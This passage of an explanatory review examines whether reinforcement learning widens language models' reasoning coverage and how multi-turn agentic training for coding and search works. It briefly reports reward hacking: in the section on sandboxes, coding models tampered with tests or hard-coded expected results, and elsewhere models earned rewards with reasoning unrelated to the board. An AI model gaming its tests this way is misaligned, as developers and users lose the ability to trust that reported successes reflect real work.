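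Distillation, which trains one model to imitate the output of a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on long chains of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its starting model at every number of attempts. A network of that size could evidently learn more than it had in pretraining. The gain came from the training text, which contained reasoning that the starting model did not produce on its own.

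That is a problem for the strongest form of the reweighting charge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that pretraining sets the upper limit on a model's performance and that no later method, including distillation, can bring out a capability the model did not acquire in pretraining. A defender could reply that the student already had these abilities in latent form, but then no experiment on coverage could count against the claim.

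### Rare solutions

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied why RL might narrow coverage. They trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, where a program checks every step, so a wrong proof cannot earn a reward by luck. After GRPO training, the model had higher coverage than the starting model for up to about 16 attempts, but lower coverage for large numbers of attempts, up to 512.

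Their explanation starts from the formula for coverage. Suppose one round of training multiplies the probability of success by 1.2, roughly what the limit on each update allows. For a theorem that the model proves half the time, this adds 10 points to first-attempt accuracy but makes no noticeable difference over 512 attempts. For a theorem that it proves once in 512 attempts, first-attempt accuracy hardly changes, but the chance of at least one proof in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. Coverage at large k therefore improves only if training makes rare successes more likely.

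When He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs for each theorem by their probability under the starting model, they found that GRPO usually made the most probable proofs more likely but almost never did so for the rarest. The objective itself does not favour common proofs, so they suspect the optimizer causes this bias.

They tried two remedies. One reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter if the model was already likely to produce it. The other takes several learning steps on each batch, so that common proofs reach the limit on updates early and later steps act on the rare ones. Both increased the share of theorems proved when many attempts were allowed. On held-out theorems, their final model proved 88.8% within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the starting model. DeepSeek's own RL-trained prover, which also used GRPO, reached 87.5%, so ordinary GRPO can also improve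 on the starting model at 128 attempts. On a harder public test, the gains were only one or two points.

KL penalties had different effects in the two studies. He et al. found that a heavier penalty stopped the decline in coverage but produced little gain. Yue et al. found that adding a small penalty lowered coverage at 128 attempts. The penalty's effect on coverage remains unsettled, and results from one training recipe may not carry over to another.

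The clearest case of wider coverage comes from a different task, writing formal specifications of what a program should do. *AuXSpec* (2026) tests a 27-billion-parameter model on 300 such problems before and after RL. The trained model led at every number of attempts up to 256, by which point it had solved 96.3% of the problems and the supervised starting model 85.7%. It solved 33 problems that the starting model missed and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might eventually have caught up. But the trained model solved 88.2% within eight attempts, more than the starting model solved in 256.

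### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that Yue and colleagues stopped training too early. The best-known argument for this is *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which claims in its title that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can widen coverage. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually help. Their runs were far shorter than R1-Zero's, and their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was about a twentieth the size of R1-Zero.

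Cai and colleagues identify an obstacle that longer training does not remove by itself. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group fails, and that is likeliest to happen on the problems that would extend the model's abilities. Their remedy runs in rounds of three steps:

1. The model tries each training problem up to 256 times, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
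2. A teacher model writes worked solutions to about 20 problems, half of them ones the model solves only rarely and half just out of its reach, and the model trains on these by imitation.
3. GRPO continues on a range of problems chosen to suit the model's current level.

After three rounds, average coverage at 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than for the five starting models, while ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points lower. The method solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts. These counts are shaky because, for one of the five models, the paper lists 86 problems as unsolved at the start, but its percentages imply about 53.

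The experiment also doesn't show that the gain came from RL. The teacher's solutions are a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to widen coverage, and Cai and colleagues report no run that chose problems the same way but had no teacher. Some of the baselines are weak. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of MATH500 on its first attempt in Cai and colleagues' tests, compared with 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' tests, so differences in prompts or settings may account for part of the improvement.

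RL might also build new skills from old ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned through RL to combine skills they already had. If a model can apply f and g separately but almost never applies one to the result of the other, rewarding the combination can make it routine. Whether that counts as a new skill or a reweighting is partly a question of definition, but the model needs the component skills first. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, in controlled synthetic tasks, RL improved reasoning only when pretraining had already established the basic skills.

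### Chess as a controlled test

Researchers cannot easily tell what pretraining contributed to an ordinary language model, because the training text is so vast. Shen and colleagues therefore pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally ran GRPO on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

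RL kept raising first-attempt accuracy throughout training, which lasted as long as 5,000 steps in some runs. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, rose for the smallest model but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly, consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues. Using extra computation for pretraining often raised coverage more than using it for RL. Longer RL training alone therefore did not reliably raise coverage.

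Pretraining also determined how much RL achieved. Shen and colleagues fitted first-attempt accuracy to

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts held-out games), N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the computation spent on RL and C_ref a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in RL computation adds the same amount, g, which grows mainly with T. A better-pretrained model thus ends up higher after the same amount of RL, and it also improves faster. The formula holds only while models are well short of a perfect score. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

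Because a chess position has few legal moves, the team could see how RL changed the probability of each one. If RL only sharpened the model, it would raise every move's starting probability to the same power and rescale. That pattern fitted the results only moderately well. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These two effects partly cancel, which helps explain why coverage hardly changed.

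Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before RL. That is too strong, because a move just under the 5% threshold would appear at least once in 16 attempts more than half the time. The result is good evidence against uniform sharpening, but weaker evidence that RL finds moves that sampling would miss.

### Getting the gain without training

If RL only sharpens the starting model, careful sampling from that model should work just as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with the power distribution, formed by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescaling. This distribution is the best policy under a KL penalty when the reward is the starting model's own log-probability of the answer, so no checker is involved.

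The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete answers, while low-temperature sampling, the usual way to make a model less random, sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives the openings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it usually chooses the second. The power distribution gives them weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favors the first, which leads to the most probable complete answer.

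Computing the power distribution exactly would mean summing over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a draft, picks a random point in it, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then compares the probabilities of the old and new endings to decide whether to keep the new one. If α = 4 and the rewrites come from the model's ordinary sampling, the program always keeps a more probable ending, and keeps one that is half as probable one time in eight.

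Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on some tasks unlike those used in the RL training, such as code. It also had higher coverage. Two later papers reduced the compute the method needs. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduces the main result, cuts the time per prompt from 4.1 minutes to 0.36, and finds a smaller benefit on a model already trained with GRPO, as the sharpening view predicts. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a sampler that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 settings.

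Power sampling did not match RL on other models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling at its original settings with RL versions of three models. The table gives first-attempt accuracy.

| Test and model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen3 4B | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH500, Qwen3 8B | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
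| MATH500, Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3 4B | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3 4B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3 8B | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3 8B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the RL gain on MATH500 and gave no consistent gain on the harder exam. The failure was partly practical, because the sampler more often ran out of space or repeated itself. The method also has a more basic limit, since it favours answers to which the model assigns high probability, and this helps only if those answers tend to be right.

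Zhang and colleagues then had the 4-billion-parameter starting model write the answers, but used the RL model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the starting model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the RL gain on 120 AIME problems. Just making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Most of the other substituted tokens were ordinary words. Simple rules that inserted "Wait" cut accuracy by more than half, although the RL model uses that word often.

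Lin and colleagues also found that preference tuning changed few tokens, but here the changes nearly doubled accuracy. The mixed model also kept more variety than the RL model. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the RL model and the starting model each solved about 61.5%. Its lead over the RL model was statistically clear, but its lead over the starting model was not. The RL model's choices were therefore better than its coverage suggests, because it lost part of its gain in judgement by giving similar answers every time.

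### Lucky answers and one-in-a-million solutions

On mathematics tests, a model can get credit for a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, and this matters more as the number of attempts grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The starting model probably benefits more than the RL model because its answers vary more. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the RL model.

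Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand. On the 25 hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved, the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 and the trained model to 23. On the AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess. Among the hardest of the rest, the starting model had sound solutions to five of six and the trained model to four of six. These samples are small, and judging soundness is not simple. They chose two solutions to illustrate the starting model's correct reasoning. One of them adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924, which is 100 too low, and then makes a second mistake of 100 that cancels the first.

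Lucky guesses still can't explain the whole pattern. Guessing almost never produces a program that passes a full set of tests, and Lean rejects every faulty proof, yet the starting models overtook the trained ones on both programming and proof tasks.

The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a new ability. Suppose training raises the probability of a solution from one in a million to one in two. The starting model has about a 0.1% chance of finding it in 1,024 attempts, so by the measures used in every study described here, the problem would almost certainly count as newly solved, even though training only reweighted a solution the model could already produce. Yue and colleagues defend 128 to 1,024 attempts as a realistic limit. By that standard, their question can be answered empirically, and the answer varies with the task and the training recipe. Training did not widen coverage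 in most of their own tests, but it did in the work on specifications and, with a modified reward, on Lean proofs.

The number of attempts that matters also depends on who is using the model. A mathematician with Lean can generate 512 proofs and discard the failures, so a trained model that solves fewer problems over that many attempts is worse for them than its starting model. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually reads one answer and has no automatic way to check it. A model that is right 42% of the time is far more useful to that person than one that is right 10% of the time, even if the second would solve a few more problems given many attempts.

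## 2025 to 2026: training over many turns in environments that respond

The dispute over coverage mostly concerned models that write one uninterrupted answer and then get a score. In multi-turn training, or agentic RL, the model acts partway through a rollout and must continue from the environment's response. The objection that the task has only one step does not apply here, but the objections about learned rewards and reweighting may still apply, depending on how developers score the rollouts and what the starting model could already do.

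### Seeing only part of the situation

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues model multi-turn training as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP separates the state, which is everything in the environment that affects what happens next, from the observation, which is the part the learner sees. For a model repairing a program, the state includes every project file and installed library, and the observation is the text the last command printed.

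Each turn t goes as follows:

1. The surroundings are in state s_t, and the model receives an observation o_t = O(s_t).
2. The model chooses an action a_t. It can write text, such as a line of reasoning, which leaves the surroundings as they were. Or it can call a tool, which fetches information or changes something.
3. The surroundings move to a new state, drawn from the probabilities P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).
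4. The model may receive a reward R(s_t, a_t). This is usually zero until the task ends, though designers can add smaller rewards for progress.

As in an ordinary MDP, training tries to maximize the expected return, Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t).

One observation rarely reveals the whole state, so the policy has to use everything it has seen so far. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for the company's code editor, the policy is

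π(a_i | x, a_1, y_1, …, a_{i−1}, y_{i−1})

where x is the task, each a is an earlier action and each y is the response to it.

The uncertainty can come from chance, as in a game with dice, or from ignorance. In a well-built sandbox (an isolated copy of a computer system), the same command usually produces the same output, but a model that hasn't opened a file can't predict its contents. Either way, looking before acting helps, as it did with the light in the two-room example.

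### One repair from start to finish

Software repair is a common task for this training. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) defines a repair task by a description, a working copy of the project and a set of tests, some of which fail before the repair. A repair counts as correct only if those tests then pass and the others still pass.

Suppose, for an invented example, that a shop's program crashes whenever a customer opens an empty basket. One rollout might go like this:

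1. The model searches the project for "basket" and opens the file where the crash occurs. A function there divides the total price by the number of items.
2. It edits the function to return nothing when the basket is empty.
3. It runs the project's tests. A test that used to pass now fails, because the invoice page, in a file the model has not opened, expects a number.
4. It reads the failure message and changes the function to return zero.
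5. It runs the tests again, sees them pass and ends the rollout.
6. The training program runs its own tests and gives a reward of 1.

The first edit changed the situation in which the model made every later decision, a feature that Sutton and Barto require of the full RL problem. The failed test also gave the model information it could not have found by thinking harder about what it had read, whereas it could have found a slip in a maths problem that way.

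The reward arrives several turns after the decisions that earned it, so the problem of assigning credit over time also returns. The simplest method, which *Self-Credit* (2026) describes for long tasks, is to give every token the model wrote the same credit, as GRPO usually does. If a quarter of the attempts at this repair succeed, every action in the successful attempt above, including the edit that broke the invoice page, gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 before any rescaling. In an attempt that found the right file but ran out of turns, every action, including the useful search, gets −0.25.

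A value network could separate these. Suppose it estimates the chance of success at 0.25 at the start, 0.40 once the model has opened the right file, 0.30 after the first edit, 0.70 after the failure message and 0.95 after the second edit. The credits are then +0.15, −0.10, +0.40 and +0.25, with a final +0.05 when the reward arrives. They still add up to 0.75, but the bad first edit now gets negative credit. It is difficult to get estimates accurate enough to use.

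### Learning when to search

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to use a search engine, in one of the first widely cited experiments of this kind. The model reasons, writes a query, receives three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and repeats this until it answers or reaches a limit. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference, so the model gets no separate reward for writing a good query or finding a useful passage.

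A rollout of this kind is one long text, part of which the model did not write. As with the game's responses in Pong, the search engine's tokens don't depend on the policy's parameters, so a correct update leaves them out:

∇J = E[Σ m_t (r − b) ∇ln π(y_t | s_t)]

where m_t is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a token the search engine returned. The other symbols are those of the REINFORCE update.

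Without the mask, the program would also compute an update for the search engine's tokens, since a language model gives a probability to any text. This would train the model to give the retrieved Wikipedia passages a higher probability after a correct answer and a lower one after a wrong answer, which has nothing to do with searching well. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask, average accuracy across seven question-answering tests fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

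With the mask, the 7-billion-parameter model did much better than the alternatives. Accuracy was 30.4% when three passages were fetched once before the model answered, and 27.6% with RL but no search engine. The largest relative gain over the single fetch was on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts in sequence, where accuracy rose from 5.8% to 19.6%. The model also learned to search more often during training, although the reward was not based on how often it searched.

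The headline gain of 41% comes from the best of four training runs at that size, all of which beat the single fetch by at least 15%. The runs differed in starting model and in training method, either GRPO or PPO, which adds a value network. The table gives average accuracy for both model sizes.

| Starting model | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, pretrained | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 39.6% | 38.5% |
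| 3 billion, pretrained | 31.2% | 30.3% |
| 3 billion, instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 32.5% |

GRPO scored about one point higher than PPO in three of the four comparisons, and PPO scored eight points higher in the other. Jin and colleagues preferred PPO because GRPO's reward collapsed in long runs. So a single reward at the end was enough to teach useful searching, and a value network made training steadier but did not consistently improve the result.

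Training a model to search is a mild form of multi-turn training, because a query doesn't change Wikipedia. A poor query wastes a turn and adds irrelevant text, but the model can search again.

### Small games where training collapsed

In some games a wrong move is permanent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small language models on four tasks chosen to differ in exactly these respects:

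- a two-armed bandit with random payouts, which takes a single turn;
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where a box pushed into a corner stays there;
- Frozen Lake, where the player crosses slippery ice and may slide in a direction it did not choose;
- WebShop, a simulated online shop.

The first three used a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the shop used one with 3 billion. Each rollout allowed up to five turns. The training program added up the rewards over the whole rollout and applied the total to everything the model wrote.

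On the bandit and Sokoban, results improved early and then collapsed. Wang and colleagues call this pattern an "Echo Trap", in which the model settles on a few phrases that have earned rewards, repeats them whatever the situation, and stops producing the variety that training needs. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards within groups of attempts fell sharply at about step 40, and the average reward collapsed at about step 90. Excluding the quarter of starting positions whose outcomes varied least extended stable training on Frozen Lake from 100 to 140 steps, and excluding half avoided the collapse.

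Wang and colleagues blame the collapse on the step from one turn to many. Their results fit that explanation poorly, because training collapsed in the single-turn bandit but not in the shop, which takes many turns. They suggest the shop was easier because the pretrained model already did well there. If so, the weakness of the starting model matters at least as much as the number of turns.

PPO, which uses a value network, did better than GRPO, which does not, on the bandit and Sokoban but worse on Frozen Lake and the shop. Wang and colleagues suspect that random sliding on Frozen Lake makes the value of a position hard to estimate, so the value network adds errors.

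Wang and colleagues' finding on reasoning is the strongest evidence here against rewarding only success. Their models had to write out their reasoning before each move. Over 200 training steps on Sokoban, this reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90, and some models earned high rewards after reasoning that did not match the board. Removing the reasoning made little difference on Sokoban (20.7% of puzzles solved, against 21.5% with it) but cut the bandit score from 100% to 81%. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents need rewards aimed at the reasoning itself. But a model that solves a fifth of the puzzles either way may be too small to plan, and larger models could behave differently.

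### Software agents trained on tests

Training models to repair software requires many projects that run reliably and have good tests. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced what it describes as the first training environment built from real GitHub issues, with the required software installed and tests that run automatically. The paper improved a 32-billion-parameter model through imitation, by fine-tuning it on 491 recorded rollouts. The share of problems the model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, rose by 13.6 points to 20.6%. An environment that responds can therefore be useful without RL, as a source of training examples.

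By 2026 teams were building these environments in bulk. KwaiKAT used one program to work out how to install and test each project and another to check the result, which raised the success rate from 16.5% to 57.2% and produced more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages. The team also deleted each project's version history, where the model could have found the real repair.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a coding agent on test results alone, with no reward for individual steps and no score from a judge model. Each rollout took tens or hundreds of tool calls, and computing each reward required starting a sandbox and running a test suite, so the team used only about 4,000 tasks. Some rollouts failed because a sandbox did not start or a connection dropped. The team removed these rollouts from their groups before computing credit, because counting them as failures would have penalized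 actions that did not cause the fault.

KwaiKAT instead used PPO with a value network, arguing that a single final reward assigns credit too coarsely. It calls its design "asymmetric", which usually means that the value network receives information the policy can't see. The value network can use this information because it isn't needed after training. KwaiKAT reports that its model ranked second to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on repository-level software tasks, but it also used imitation, hints, several specialist models and other changes, so the ranking doesn't show how much the value network contributed.

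Other laboratories have moved towards RL for agents. Zhipu AI trained an earlier model with self-distillation (training a model on its own best outputs) and supervision by final outcomes, and *GLM-5* (2026) describes the company's change to RL on long interactions.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor documents its training in unusual detail. It began with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and continued pretraining it on a large amount of code. It then ran RL on coding tasks inside a copy of its own product, where the model could edit files, run commands, and search the project and the web. It used a policy gradient method that compares several rollouts of the same task, with a KL penalty and no value network.

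A long repair can exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once. When Composer 2 nears that limit, it writes a summary and continues from it. Every token in the chain, summaries included, gets the same final reward. If a summary at turn 50 omits the name of the faulty file, the omission may cause problems at turn 80, and training can discourage such summaries only because rollouts that contain them fail more often.

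Cursor changed GRPO's formula by leaving out the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which matters when rewards have several parts. Suppose all 16 rollouts pass the tests, but eight score 1.00 and eight score 1.01 because of a small bonus for style. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.005, would give credits of −1 and +1, the same as if eight had failed the tests and eight had passed.

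Besides correctness, Cursor rewarded coding style and communication, and penalised habits such as leaving a to-do list unfinished. It also added a penalty for length that rises steeply at first and then levels off, so that the model answers easy requests quickly and works longer on hard ones. During training the model began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times to use only the terminal. Cursor occasionally added new rewards to deal with such behaviour, whereas in chess the rules that determine the reward don't need to be revised during training.

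Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, which is drawn from its engineers' coding sessions, up from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On the public Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. Cursor measured a rise from 65.1% to 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, but Kimi's developers had reported 73.0% for their model with their own tools, which would leave almost no gain. These comparisons combine the effects of continued pretraining and RL. Cursor also tested a smaller model separately and found that more pretraining on code led to higher reward after the same number of RL steps, as Shen and colleagues had found in chess.

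Cursor also tracked coverage during the RL stage and found that both the average score and the best result among K attempts rose throughout. It concludes that RL was not merely reweighting a fixed pool of solutions. The strength of this evidence depends on K, because in Yue and colleagues' experiments the trained models also outperformed the base models when each problem got only a few attempts.

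Long tasks do give RL more room to widen coverage. Suppose a repair takes 30 decisions and the starting model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the repair about once in 800 attempts, so 128 attempts would include a success only 15% of the time. If training raises the reliability of each decision to 95%, the model succeeds in 21% of single attempts and almost certainly at least once in 128. The starting model already made each correct decision often, but it completed the whole repair so rarely that the trained model's success counts as a new ability for practical purposes.

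### Credit for single turns

Results from Cursor and *Rufus-Air* suggest that a reward given only at the end can be enough to train a model that starts out strong. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues the same for long interactive tasks, and gives the trained policy more context and more turns instead of adding rewards for individual steps.

The best evidence for finer credit comes from small simulations. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares three methods on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on the simulated shop. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO completed 72.8% of the household tasks. With GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same state in different rollouts, it completed 86.7%, and with a later method, HGPO, 92.8%. In the shop, the figures were 56.8%, 65.0% and 71.5%. Adding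 some credit for groups in which every attempt failed raised all these figures by roughly 2 to 7 points.

Comparing actions from the same state requires rollouts to reach that state, which happens often in a simulated kitchen with a few rooms. But two attempts to repair a large program may never have the same files again after the first edit. Developers could instead save the sandbox at some turn and run several continuations from there, as they can from an earlier point in plain text, which would estimate that turn's value directly. Cursor's system can copy a running sandbox, including its memory, though Cursor mentions using this for recovery and later inspection.

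Other methods build an estimator. *VETTA* (2026) trains one value estimate for whole turns, which measures whether a command was useful, and another for tokens within a turn, which measures which words in the command mattered. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier search method, IGPO, that credits each query with the change it makes in the probability of the correct answer. In simplified form, if the first search leaves that probability at 5% and the second raises it to 60%, the first gets nothing and the second gets ln(0.60/0.05), about 2.5. The paper's newer method computes the probability from the question and the retrieved documents alone, which prevents the policy from earning credit by stating the answer in its own reasoning.

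Credit for single turns can also teach a policy to pad its rollouts with useless turns. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) avoids such credit for this reason. A reward of 0.01 for each harmless turn, for example, would make 50 pointless turns worth half as much as a finished task. The value-network method in the repair example avoids the problem if its estimates are right, since a turn that leaves the chance of success unchanged earns zero. But the paper also rejects a value network, because the paper's reward combines two large penalties with a finer grade, and a network fitted to that reward would learn the penalties first and rank rollouts wrongly.

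A language model can also grade every turn, as in TARL, a method described in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). This gives frequent feedback but brings back a learned judge.

### Inside the sandbox and outside it

Multi-turn training clearly meets two of the five criteria from the older literature, because the model learns from evaluated trials and its actions change the situations it faces later. Software repair is therefore an example of Sutton and Barto's full RL problem, as are the Atari games used in 2017.

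A coding agent can change files, so it meets the criterion that the reward lies outside the learner's control only if the developers protect the tests. KwaiKAT found successful rollouts in which the model had tampered with tests or hard-coded the expected results, and removed these rollouts or gave them less weight. People also choose what the tests cover, and a repair that passes may still be poor. KwaiKAT also graded the process, including whether the model located the fault before editing and kept the change small.

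How far training explores beyond the model's starting behaviour varies. Random actions would almost never repair a large program, so developers depend on a starting model that sometimes succeeds. When KwaiKAT gave its model hints about what to inspect, the pass rate on tasks it had never solved rose to about 20%. The team then had the model rewrite the solution without the hints and kept the result as training data. This is closer to teaching than to trial and error, though it gives later RL some successes to reward.

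During use, Composer 2 can adapt to a user's project through the text in its context, including its own summaries, but its parameters do not change until Cursor trains it again.

The environments are also simpler than the settings in which people use these models. Every rollout in a group starts from an identical copy of the project so that the results can be compared fairly, and the sandbox is deleted afterwards. A mistake in training therefore affects only the reward, whereas in real use a deleted database may be lost permanently, and nobody can restart a company from the same state 16 times to compare decisions. KwaiKAT installs dependency updates in advance when they are not part of the programming problem, which removes a chore that real developers face. It also deliberately adds command failures and noisy logs to make the environments more realistic. Training with resets can still be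 RL, since games reset too, but resets limit what the model can learn about consequences that outlast a task.

Zhang and colleagues call the move to agentic RL a "paradigm shift". Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* and credit this training with meta-reasoning and self-reflection. They offer formulas and a survey of designs, but little evidence for these abilities. The phrase is fair as a description of the task, because a language model that must act on incomplete information, and whose actions affect the rest of the rollout, faces a kind of problem that RLHF never posed.

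It is less fair for the methods, because GRPO and PPO carried over from single answers with little change except the mask, and RL researchers had studied the problem itself for decades. Zhang and colleagues' formal objective is also more elaborate than the ones most of these systems used. It discounts later rewards, with γ below 1, and allows a reward at each step. Wang and colleagues set γ to 1, and Jin and colleagues, the *Rufus-Air* team and Cursor all gave the whole rollout one final reward.

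## How predictions about the power of this training turned out

LeCun meant his 2016 cake, with RL as the cherry on top, as a description of machine learning at the time, but it can also be read as a forecast of how much RL would contribute. The layers stood for how much information each kind of learning gives a program, and RL gives only an occasional reward. If the layers stand for computation instead, the picture fitted InstructGPT but not some later models. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with a chart in which RL took about as much computation as pretraining. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford reproduced the chart in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), and thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point but had not quite reached it.

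By information, RL's share is still tiny. Several later forecasts depend on which of the two measures matters more.

### Karpathy's forecasts, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Karpathy predicted that if someone found actual rewards for open-ended problems, a language model trained on those rewards might solve such problems better than people. The models o1 and R1 soon supported part of this prediction, since RL brought large gains on problems where a program could check the answer.

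In 2025 he came to doubt RL more generally. The Decoder reported that he called its reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, and thought them a poor way to teach intellectual problem solving. He still expected RL fine-tuning to grow substantially, because it produces better behaviour than imitating human answers does. But he thought real breakthroughs would need ways of learning that nobody had yet invented, such as "system prompt learning", in which a model keeps its lessons as text instead of changing its parameters. He also favoured training in environments where a model acts and sees the result.

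The forecast of growth was right, and by 2026 teams such as KwaiKAT were building training environments by the hundred thousand. The forecast about breakthroughs had no date, so it is hard to judge.

In October 2025 Karpathy also criticized RL for judging a long attempt by one final score, which is a noisy way to learn. The same month he called the excitement about AI agents exaggerated and said that the products were far from ready for real work. He changed his mind about the products within months. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he thought that agents had barely worked before December 2025 and had since become reliable, which he credited to better models and their ability to stay on task for longer. His complaint about the final score could still be right, because a wasteful training method can produce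 a good product if developers spend enough on it.

The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his 2026 argument that code and mathematics have improved more than writing or consulting because RL works best where a system can check results automatically. It adds that a rumoured "universal verifier" from OpenAI, which would have extended this training to every field, had not appeared. The pattern fits his 2024 forecast, but checkable rewards may not be the only reason for it, since programmers and mathematicians also publish far more worked examples than consultants do.

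### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton made a more ambitious forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025). They argued that agents would soon learn mainly from acting and seeing what happens, and that the data agents generated would far exceed the human data used until then. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

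Silver and Sutton object that RLHF relies on what they call prejudgement, as when an expert judges a cake recipe by reading it. If someone instead eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, the reward is still a human opinion, but it is grounded because it measures a consequence. They think relying on prejudgement usually puts a ceiling on the agent, which can't discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. That ceiling may be above the level of work people usually produce, since raters can recognize better work when they see it, as they did with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

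The forecast has been partly correct. Coding agents now act in environments that respond, and their rewards come from running the code. But Silver and Sutton also expected agents to adapt over months or years in "streams" of experience, and Composer 2 and similar models do not do this.

Human data also remains important. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes companies that hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write example answers and grading criteria. He says this industry earns billions of dollars a year.

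Sutton went further in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that language models have no goal, because predicting the next token doesn't influence which token arrives. Without a goal, he reasoned, there is no right thing to say, and so no ground truth. In his view, pretraining therefore can't supply prior knowledge, because prior knowledge has to be an initial belief about some truth. He concluded that a language model is the wrong foundation for learning from experience.

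Patel replied that a model that wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that mathematics is different because a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He compared this to planning, and said the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

The exception seems to extend beyond mathematics to coding agents, which have a goal set by tests and have to learn the consequences of their commands. Sutton also accepts that people can supply prior knowledge once a reward defines the right action, and a language model trained on a reward appears to meet that condition. His stronger point is that an unexpected event during ordinary use doesn't change the model's parameters.

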